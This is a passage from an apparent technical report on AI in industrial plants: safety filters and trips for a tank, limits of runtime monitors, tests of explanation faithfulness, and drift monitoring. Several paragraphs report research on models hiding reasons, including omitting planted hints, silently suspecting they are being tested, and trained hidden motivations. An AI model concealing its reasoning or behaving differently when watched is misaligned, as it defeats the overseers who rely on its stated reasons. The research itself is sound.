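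For the tank, the backup plan is to close the inlet valve. If the level is 8.35 m and the AI asks for full inflow for the next 10 seconds, the level would rise by 0.1 m in that time and could rise another 0.6 m while the valve closes, reaching 9.05 m. At an inflow of *q* m³/s, the level rises by at most *q* metres in the 10 seconds and 6*q* metres while the valve closes. The total, 7*q*, must not exceed the 0.65 m left below the 9 m limit, so the filter lowers the inflow to about 0.093 m³/s. The Simplex switch would already have closed the valve.

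The proof is again by induction. After the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the simple controller can add one step to the end. So if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves this for linear systems, including those with bounded disturbances.

For nonlinear processes with an uncertain model, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that surrounds the predicted path with a widening tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability. The guarantee is calculated rather than estimated from test failures, but it is no longer strict because it holds only with that probability.

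### The independent trip

The trip works like a very simple Simplex switch that can only close the valve. With the slower valve, it must act by the time the level reaches 8.4 m, the highest recoverable level.

Suppose the trip's sensor reads 0.5 m low. When it shows 8.4 m, the true level is 8.9 m, and the liquid can rise to 9.5 m. The guarantee no longer holds because the reading was wrong, even though the logic and the valve worked as assumed in the proof.

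Engineers can allow for sensor error in the proof. If the reading is never more than 0.5 m too low, a trip set at 7.9 m keeps the true level at or below 9 m. The 0.5 m margin takes up 5 m³ of the tank's 90 m³ capacity. The 0.5 m figure has to come from calibration and tests.

The filter's barrier also has to be below the trip level of 8.4 m. A barrier set at 9 m would let the AI fill the tank past that level and set off the trip every time. If engineers set the barrier at 8.3 m instead, the AI can use full inflow up to 7.3 m, and the trip acts only when something else has failed. The filter and the trip need separate level sensors.

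### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that any monitor that watches a program step by step, and stops it when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. For example, "the inlet valve never opens during cleaning" is a safety property, but "the pump always restarts eventually" is not, because the pump may still restart however long it has been idle.

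Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the monitor can prevent.

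Two plant rules that look alike fall on different sides of this line:

- **Enforceable:** after a high-level alarm, the inlet valve must not open for ten minutes. Opening the valve takes a command, which the monitor can refuse.
- **Not enforceable:** cooling water must reach the reactor within 30 seconds of a high-temperature alarm. If no water arrives, refusing commands does not help.

More powerful monitors, like those of Lanotte and colleagues, can insert commands as well as block them. According to *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020), they can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could open the cooling valve itself when the alarm sounds. This guarantees that the command is sent, but water may still not flow if the valve sticks or the cooling pump has lost power.

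By the same reasoning, no monitor can directly enforce the tank's 9 m limit. It can only detect the liquid passing 9 m, and by then refusing a command can't prevent the breach. Engineers have to translate the limit into a rule about commands, such as "no inflow above 8.4 m", which requires a model of the tank.

### Text filters and action filters

Guardrails for language models mostly check text, and no comparable proof exists for them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) reviews the usual methods and concludes that they mainly reduce risk statistically. Training on human preferences covers only a sparse sample of possible conversations. Instructions in a prompt cannot force the model to follow them. A classifier that screens the output is itself a model trained on a finite set of examples, with fixed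 categories.

The proofs for the tank require a defined set of safe states and a model of how each command changes the state. For text, nobody can write the set of harmless sentences as a formula, and there is no reliable model of what a reader will do next.

Developers can still guarantee the form of a language model's text, for example by restricting its answer to a number between 0 and 0.1. On the tank, this limits the set-point but does not stop the level from rising too far.

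The command "set the inflow to 0.1 m³/s" is harmless when the level is 5 m and dangerous when it is 8.9 m. A classifier that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two cases. A filter on the action can, because it checks the proposed inflow against the measured level using a simple law that relates them. The barrier proof would hold unchanged if a language model, rather than a conventional AI controller, chose the inflow.

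*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives a similar example from a warehouse. A robot receives the instruction "move to the target pallet", which any text filter would pass. It is travelling at 1.2 m/s, reacts after 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 m/s². Including a 0.2 m margin, it needs 0.95 m to stop. If something blocks its view and only 0.8 m is reliably clear, a check on the action should stop it.

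The check fails if an outdated map shows the aisle as empty. The head of the vendor STATE16, Or, argues that a barrier function cannot verify its own inputs and that plants need a separate check for this. He may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the example of the tank's faulty level sensor supports it.

An action filter also covers only the commands that pass through it. If a language model advises an operator to open a manual bypass, a filter on the AI's set point has no effect. The trip can still help if its valve also closes off the bypass.

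### Wrong process models

The most common objection to these proofs is that they apply to a model of the plant rather than the plant itself. Hobbs and colleagues accept this and say a guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. The consequences depend on the kind of modelling error.

If the tank's outlet is shut and the pump delivers 10% more than the filter commands, the barrier still works, because the excess shrinks with the command as the level nears 9 m. A constant error is worse. If the outflow meter shows 0.05 m³/s when only 0.045 m³/s is leaving, the filter permits 0.005 m³/s too much at every level, and the liquid can settle at 9.05 m.

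*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed process stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. Engineers can compensate by shrinking the intended set. On the tank, they could set the barrier 0.05 m lower, or subtract the largest possible meter error from the permitted inflow. Predictive filters handle disturbances similarly, by tightening the limits in the plan.

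The technical reply is sound as long as engineers know how large the error can be. If they estimate this limit from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. Schoellig and colleagues warn that one common type of learned model underestimates its own error when engineers choose the wrong form for it.

### Incomplete rules

A filter that prevents overfilling does not stop the pump from running dry unless someone writes a rule for that too. Existing rules can also have gaps. Schneider notes that a ban on sending messages works only if engineers have found every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The tank may have a bypass line or a cleaning hose that no rule mentions.

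Formal rules have the advantage that engineers can examine them before use. Schneider suggests deriving their consequences, trying them on scenarios or building a prototype. A HAZOP study can help identify missing rules.

Adding rules is simple for a monitor that only stops a program, because running several such monitors together enforces all their rules. It is harder for a filter that must always output a command, because two reasonable rules can together forbid every command. For example, the pump's minimum running time and the level limit conflict if the pump starts at 8.8 m. Building a shield from all the rules at once reveals these conflicts during design, but none of these methods can show that the list of rules is complete.

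### No reachable safe state

A tank is safe when its inlet valve is closed, but some processes cannot stop, and their safe state can be a pattern of operation. Hobbs and colleagues mention fixed-wing aircraft, which can fly in a circle while they wait. For a reactor that must not lose cooling, engineers might choose a state with the feed off and the coolant running.

Sometimes the equipment cannot reach any safe state. If the tank's inlet valve leaks 0.005 m³/s when closed and the outlet is shut, the level rises from 8.5 m to 9 m in 1,000 seconds. No software command to the pump or the valve can prevent this if liquid keeps arriving under pressure, so the tank needs an overflow pipe or a drain.

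A large disturbance can also push a process out of its safe set, so that the filter finds no valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the predictive filter so that it steers the process back. A simpler approach is to permit violations but penalize them heavily. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for well-behaved (convex) problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the plan violates a limit only when no plan could respect them all. This is useful in an emergency, but it no longer guarantees that the process will always stay within its limits.

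### Lost output

Caution reduces output. In the tank example, filling from 8 m to 8.9 m takes 90 seconds at full inflow, but at least 230 seconds with the barrier and *a* = 0.01.

Engineers can recover most of this by choosing a larger *a*. With *a* = 0.05, full inflow is possible up to 8.8 m and filling takes about 94 seconds. But the filter has to run at least every 20 seconds, and the pump has to respond in much less time than that. A plant can therefore recover lost output with faster equipment, or with a better model that needs smaller margins.

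A Simplex design is limited by the size of the region engineers can certify for the baseline controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) proposes switching between several verified controllers to suit the situation, which gives the advanced controller more room to operate.

They also criticise safety filters for chattering, which means switching rapidly back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues, however, say barrier methods make smooth corrections. In a Simplex design, a latch reduces chattering by keeping the baseline controller in charge, once it has taken over, until a release condition is met. On the tank, the baseline controller might take over above 8.3 m and return control to the AI only below 8 m, which reduces output a little further.

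A filter's corrections can also leave a process stuck at a stable operating point that nobody intended, as the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) indicates. The process would still be within its limits, so a safety alarm would not reveal the problem, but a log of how often and how far the filter changes the AI's commands would.

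## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model

The pump predictor has no safety filter behind it, so a maintenance planner who doubts a forecast has to rely on the explanation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. Unfaithful explanations can be just as convincing, especially if they name the sensor the planner already suspected.

### How explanations are produced

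An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow its calculation directly. If a pump's failure score is 1.5 × temperature + vibration, an engineer can see that each extra degree adds 1.5 to the score. Nobody can read a neural network with thousands of weights this way, so developers use a second method to explain its outputs afterwards.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. SHAP, a common method, starts with every input at a reference value, the baseline. It then switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, measures how much the output changes at each step, and averages the changes for each input over every possible order. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs gradually from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the model's sensitivity to each one along the way. Occlusion blanks out one part of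 the input at a time and measures the change in the output.

For camera images, developers usually show attributions as a heatmap, which colours the regions that mattered most. Grad-CAM computes a heatmap from the late layers of an image network. Attention maps show which parts of the input a network weighted most heavily when it combined them.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, an alarm would not have sounded if the temperature had been 10 degrees lower. A language model can also generate an explanation in words, often in a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer.

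An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model's prediction is wrong. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) uses SHAP to explain failure predictions for Scania trucks. In its test results, 4,903 trucks were not close to failure, but the model put 2,928 of them in the most urgent class. SHAP can show which readings led to each false alarm, but not that the alarm was false.

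### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a pump's temperature is 2 and its vibration is 3, in scaled units, and the baseline for both is zero. One predictor multiplies the two readings to get its failure score, and another computes 1.5 × temperature + vibration, so both output 6.

For the multiplying predictor, SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can switch. If temperature switches first, the score stays at 2 × 0 = 0, and vibration then raises it to 6. If vibration switches first, the score stays at 0 until temperature raises it to 6. Each input's average contribution is therefore 3. For the adding predictor, temperature contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 and vibration contributes 3 in either order. Integrated Gradients also assigns 3 to each input for both predictors.

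| | Temperature × vibration | 1.5 × temperature + vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Output now | 6 | 6 |
| SHAP shares (temperature, vibration) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Output if the temperature doubles | 12 | 9 |
| Temperature at which the score falls to 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The shares are correct by SHAP's definition, because they divide the difference between the output and the baseline output. But they do not show how the score would change if the pump ran hotter, which is probably what the planner wants to know.

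Two other explanations, the gradient and a counterfactual, do distinguish the predictors. The gradient, which is the model's sensitivity at the current readings, is 3 per unit of temperature for the first predictor and 1.5 for the second. For the counterfactual, suppose the plant raises an alarm at scores above 4.5. To clear it, the temperature has to fall to 1.5 for one predictor and to 1 for the other.

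SHAP shares also depend on the baseline. If engineers decide 1 is the normal reading for both sensors and use it as the baseline instead of zero, the multiplying predictor's shares become 2 for temperature and 3 for vibration. Vibration now looks like the main cause, although neither the pump nor the predictor has changed.

### The limits theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone.

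The theorem has two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose an engineer sees only the attribution and wants to know whether the failure score rises or falls with temperature. Let *p* be the chance of recognising a model whose score rises and *q* the chance of recognising one whose score falls, each for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem is that *p* + *q* ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so for the hardest models the attribution is no better than a guess.

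The proof changes a model's behaviour far from the current readings to give its attribution any chosen value, while leaving its behaviour nearby unchanged. Two models whose only input is temperature, *x*, show how this can happen. One outputs *x* and the other outputs *x*(4 − *x*). Both output 3 at *x* = 3 and 0 at the baseline of zero, so temperature gets an attribution of 3 in each. But if the temperature rises to 4, the first model's output rises to 4 and the second's falls to 0.

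This is a worst-case result, and attributions might still work for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, none industrial. They trained ten networks on each dataset and, for 20 examples per dataset, checked whether attributions revealed which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

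Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and the question is whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs at random settings have about a 92% chance of detecting such a sensitivity to a single input. With ten inputs varying together, reaching a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs. These take only 20 seconds if each run takes a millisecond, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some runs will also use combinations that never occur, such as violent vibration in a cold pump that is switched off.

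#### Correlated inputs

A worn bearing makes a pump both hotter and shakier, so two predictors trained on the same records can be equally accurate even if one relies mainly on temperature and the other on vibration. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no ranking of inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order). A faithful ranking puts temperature first for one predictor and vibration first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both.

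One solution is to credit groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to single inputs fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes networks that assign credit to groups as part of their calculation. For the multiplying predictor, a group explanation would be "temperature and vibration together: 6". This is more accurate than giving each reading a credit of 3, since neither raises the score on its own, but it still does not show that the predictor multiplies them.

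### Tests on industrial data

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One measure only checks that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the change in output. SHAP passes this check automatically, as it does for both pump predictors. In a deletion test, which is more demanding, the tester blanks out the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change quickly.

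*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports deletion tests on models that predict how many cycles a jet engine has left. The data came from a NASA simulation, and the main tests used 40 engines. The table shows how far deleting the top 20% of readings moved the forecast, and how similar the rankings stayed under two kinds of change (1 means identical).

| Method | Change in forecast | Similarity with 5% sensor noise | Similarity after retraining |
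|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 36 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention map | 13 cycles | 0.98 | Not tested |

Sensor noise barely affected any of the three methods, including the attention map, which was the least faithful. A heatmap that stays steady from one reading to the next may therefore still highlight the wrong sensors. Retraining had a much larger effect. The two models were trained on data from the same engines and differed only in their random starting point, but their explanations agreed only moderately. If a plant retrains its predictor every month, the explanations it gets for a pump may change even when the pump's condition has not.

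The results favour occlusion and Integrated Gradients over attention, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating attention weights only as a visualisation. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because they tested attention on a different type of network from the other two methods, and their attention map could highlight moments in time but not individual sensors. Occlusion also has an advantage because it ranks readings by the effect of setting them to zero, and the test also sets readings to zero. Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with deleting random readings, which would have been a useful baseline.

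Results for image inspection are less clear-cut. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested heatmaps for networks that recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using about 173,000 labelled wafer maps. They blanked out pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, starting with the most important, and measured how much confidence the network kept as pixels were removed. A low score means that the network relied on the pixels the heatmap ranked highest.

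An attention-based heatmap scored 0.211 on one type of network, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three others. RISE, which measures the effect of many random masks without using the network's internals, scored about 0.1 on all four. The network with the attention-based heatmap was less accurate at classifying wafers than the others, so a plant that picks the most accurate network does not necessarily get the most faithful heatmaps.

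When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ranking of the network types reversed. This may be because a wafer map with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network reacts partly to the holes themselves. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of model, explanation method and type of deletion. Buyers can therefore learn very little from an advertised faithfulness score if the supplier doesn't name the type of deletion.

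Attention did worst in the engine study but beat Grad-CAM in the wafer study. These results do not contradict each other, because the engine study used only the last layer's attention, whereas the wafer study combined attention from all layers. Still, they mean that a plant has to test a method on its own model rather than choose it by its general reputation.

### Interpretable models as an alternative

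In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She warns that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and doubts that anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision. It complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

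The two pump predictors support Rudin's argument for interpretable models. Both formulas are short, and anyone who reads them can work out what happens when the temperature doubles. SHAP replaces each formula with two numbers that hide the difference between the predictors. The existence of many equally accurate models also supports her argument, because one of them may be simple enough to read.

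Interpretable models may work for camera images, such as those the forklift's AI needs to recognise people, as well as for a dozen sensor readings. Rudin lists computer vision among the fields where they could replace black boxes, and Jia and colleagues mention a wafer classifier built from readable fuzzy rules. Whether such a model is accurate enough has to be checked for each task.

Another reply is that an engineer with a specific question may not need to read the model. Repeated runs can show whether a forecast depends on vibration, even if nobody understands the network. But engineers can test only for dependences they think of, whereas a readable formula can also reveal one that nobody suspected, such as a weight on the day of the week.

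Readable models can also mislead people about causes. A formula may give temperature a large weight because a worn bearing causes both the heat and the pump's failure, not because heat damages the pump. Cooling the pump would then lower the score without fixing the bearing.

The plant can easily resolve the dispute over the pump predictor by training a simple model on the same records and comparing the two on failures that neither was trained on. If the simple model misses no more failures and raises no more false alarms, the black box has no advantage. If the black box is clearly better, the comparison shows how much accuracy the plant would give up for a model that its engineers can read.

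### Reasons that a language model states

According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), written reasoning counts as an explanation only if its steps affect the conclusion and disclose every critical cause. Suppose a language model recommends a new bearing "because vibration is high", but would have said the same at any vibration level because an old note in the maintenance log lists the bearing as due for replacement. The reasoning sounds plausible but fails both conditions, because the vibration level didn't affect the recommendation and the reasoning omits the note that did.

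*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests that researchers use on the reasoning itself:

- They ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- They insert a mistake. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change.
- They rephrase the reasoning without altering its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
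- They replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, it did not depend on the reasoning.

A tester could change "vibration is 3" to "vibration is 0.3" in the written reasoning and see whether the model still recommends replacing the bearing.

Other tests check explanations for omissions. Researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its explanation. In a 2025 experiment cited by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that followed the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

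*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single percentage applies to a model in every setting. Much of this research uses exam questions and mathematics problems, so the rates for pump alarms could be higher or lower. But even the best of the 12 models was unfaithful in about one case in ten, which is too often for a safety engineer to accept a stated reason without checking it.

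*Position* (2026) describes a check that suits plants better, because it changes the facts of the case instead of the written reasoning. If the explanation gives vibration as the deciding factor, the tester lowers the vibration in the input and runs the model again. The recommendation should change as the explanation implies. A language model's output can vary between runs, so the tester needs to run each version several times to tell a real change from chance.

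### How far internal explanation has come

Interpretability researchers try to explain large models by studying the activity of their artificial neurons. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team at the AI company Anthropic had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now favours research that can help safety work within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

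Lindsey's reason is partly that written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A plant that relies on a language model's stated reasons should repeat its checks whenever the supplier changes the model.

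Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes a snapshot of that activity in words. A second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. In a test of whether models take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this.

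To test how much the tool helps, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with under 3% without it. The descriptions sometimes include made-up details, such as phrases that were not in the prompt. A close match shows that a description carries information about the activity, but some of its statements may still be false. The tool writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each snapshot, so running it on everything a model does would take too much computing.

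Other researchers are more hopeful about reading networks directly, although many thought for years that single neurons mixed unrelated concepts too thoroughly to be interpreted. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

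Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each neuron represents would not explain why a model recommended a new bearing. An engineer would need to know how thousands of neurons combined to produce that recommendation. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

### What an inspector can verify

To test an explanation, an inspector needs a copy of the exact model that produced it, the input the model received and, for SHAP, the baseline. The test depends on the kind of explanation.

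| Explanation | Check | What the check cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Recalculate the output by hand and confirm that the installed software uses the same formula | Whether the weights reflect real causes of failure |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients | Recompute the shares and confirm that they add up | How the output would respond to a change |
| Heatmap | Blank out the highlighted regions, then random regions of equal size, with two kinds of fill | Whether the network would highlight the same regions after retraining |
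| Counterfactual | Run the model on the changed input | Whether the change is physically possible or would help the pump |
| Stated reasons | Change the fact that the model called decisive and run it several times | Whether the model left out causes that the inspector did not test |
| Text translated from internal activity | Compare any claims about the input with the actual input | Whether claims about the model's reasoning are true |

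Counterfactual explanations are the quickest to check. If the explanation for the pump alarm is that the score would fall to 4.5 at a temperature of 1.5, running the predictor once at that temperature tests it. The multiplying predictor outputs 4.5, which confirms the explanation for that model, but the explanation is false for the adding predictor, which outputs 5.25.

Inspectors can't run any of these checks on a saved heatmap image without the model. Plants that retrain their models therefore need to archive each version and its inputs. If the model runs in a supplier's cloud, the purchase contract must require the supplier to keep old versions and let an inspector run them.

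## What live monitoring can detect, and how soon

Live monitoring relies on the same archive of models and inputs that an inspector needs after an accident. With these records, a plant can check its AI every day or every minute and perhaps catch a problem before it does harm.

### From the log to the fallback

A monitoring system for the tank's two AI systems could work as follows:

1. A log stores every input and output with the time, the model version and what the equipment or the crew then did, whether or not the law requires it.
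2. Input checks reject readings that cannot be right. The level rises by at most 0.01 m/s, so a jump from 5 m to 6 m within a second is a sensor fault. A reading that stays at exactly 5 m, without the usual noise, is also suspect.
3. A drift test compares recent inputs with the training data.
4. An uncertainty estimate shows how far to trust each output. Engineers might train five versions of the pump predictor and treat a forecast as doubtful when the five disagree, though all five may share a mistake.
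5. Once the plant knows the outcomes, it compares them with the forecasts.
6. Thresholds turn these measurements into alarms, each with a person who must respond.
7. If the alarm is serious, the plant falls back to non-AI control, for example a fixed inflow that stops at 7 m. Engineers look for the cause and retrain the model if that would help.

Retraining is the wrong response if a sensor has failed. If a vibration sensor reads 20% low, a model retrained on its readings learns to treat the low values as normal, and its forecasts may be wrong again once the crew replaces the sensor. Retraining also restarts the count of failure-free hours.

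The thresholds are hard to set. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed ones do not work for industrial data, because the statistics fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. Its method measures how much each new batch of data differs from a reference period and compares that difference with those of earlier batches. A pump that runs hotter every summer would no longer trigger an alarm every June. However, a slow enough drift could widen the range of differences the method accepts.

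### A drift test

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which NIST's *KOLMOGOROV SMIRNOV TWO SAMPLE* describes, checks whether two sets of readings could come from the same distribution. For the pump, these might be vibration readings from the training period and from last week. For each value *x*, let *E*₁(*x*) be the share of training readings below *x* and *E*₂(*x*) the share of recent readings below *x*. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

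*D* = max |*E*₁(*x*) − *E*₂(*x*)|

If nothing has changed, *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) ÷ *nm*) only 5% of the time, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of readings. Suppose the plant has 200 readings from each period, and 80% of the training readings were below 3 mm/s but only 60% of last week's were. If that is the largest gap, *D* is 0.2. This exceeds the limit of 1.36 × √(400 ÷ 40,000) = 0.136, so the test signals drift.

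With 20 readings from each period, the limit is 0.43 and the test would not flag the same gap. With 20,000 readings from each, the limit is 0.0136, so the test flags a gap of 1.5 percentage points that may make no difference to the forecasts. The result therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change.

The test can also miss real changes. In an example from NIST, it detected no significant difference between 50 random numbers and 45 others from a distribution whose spread was 30% narrower.

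False alarms accumulate when a plant runs many tests. Testing 20 sensors every week at the 5% level gives 20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52 false alarms a year. The true number may be higher, because the formula assumes independent readings. Vibration readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so 200 of them carry much less information than 200 independent readings.

### A cumulative-sum chart

An ordinary control chart judges each reading separately and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the deviations, so it responds sooner to a small shift that lasts. For upward shifts, the formula in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* is

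*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

where *y*ᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which reading *i* exceeds the normal mean. The sum *C* starts at zero. The allowance *k*, usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, keeps ordinary noise from building up. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. A second sum does the same for downward shifts.

The chapter works through simulated readings with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the mean is about 56.5. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the sum develops like this:

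| Reading | Value | Deviation *y* | Sum *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91, alarm |

The alarm sounds on the fifth reading after the shift. The ordinary chart raises no alarm, because none of the 15 readings is more than three standard deviations from 50.

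The next table gives the average number of readings before an alarm. In the first row nothing has changed, so every alarm is false.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Ordinary chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart is better at detecting small shifts but slightly slower to detect large ones, so engineers often run both charts. They can also start the sum at *h*/2 after a repair or retraining, when they are less sure that the system is working properly. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 readings to about 6, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

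The chart gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings, so the time between false alarms depends on how often the plant takes readings. With one reading a day, a false alarm comes about every 15 months, and the chart takes about ten days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. With one reading a minute, a false alarm comes about every eight hours, and the chart detects the same shift in about ten minutes. Raising the alarm threshold *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

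### Changed data and lost accuracy

Engineers can apply either method to the model's inputs or to its errors, and the two choices detect different problems. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

Inputs can change without making the predictor less accurate. If the plant starts running the pump mostly at night, the temperature readings fall and a drift test raises an alarm. But if the training data included enough cold nights, the predictor is as accurate as before.

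Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the plant switches to a cheaper bearing that fails at a vibration of 4 mm/s, whereas the old one lasted until 6. The daily readings look the same as before, so a drift test on them detects no change, but the predictor now gives its warnings too late, and the plant can learn this only from the failures.

Cerqueira and colleagues introduced known changes into seven real datasets, 50 times for each type of change, and tested 14 detectors. They scored each detector by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real changes detected). One detector, which monitors only the inputs, scored 0.98 when the inputs suddenly changed places and 0 when the inputs stayed the same but the correct answers changed. It also missed some changes in the inputs, scoring only 0.02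 when the high values of one input disappeared.

Most of the other detectors track the model's errors. SEED, one of the two most consistent, scored 0.61 when the inputs changed places and 0.37 when the answers changed. Another, GMA, detected at least 97% of changes of every type, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false. These results may well overstate how the detectors would perform in practice, because Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled the data, which removes seasonal and other patterns over time, and gave the detectors every outcome immediately.

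Gradual drift is harder to detect than sudden drift. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) found this pattern with ten detectors on 16 datasets in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*. This is a problem for industrial plants because, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes, their equipment drifts as it ages.

They also found that a detector's performance depends on the model it monitors. On one stream of gradually changing data, a detector called DDM averaged about 238,000 readings between false alarms with one model and about 1,400 with another. Cerqueira and colleagues report that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same across five models, but the detectors' scores varied widely. The Page-Hinkley detector, for example, scored 0 with two of the models and 0.78 with a third. A plant should therefore test a detector together with the model it will monitor.

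### Outcomes that arrive late or never

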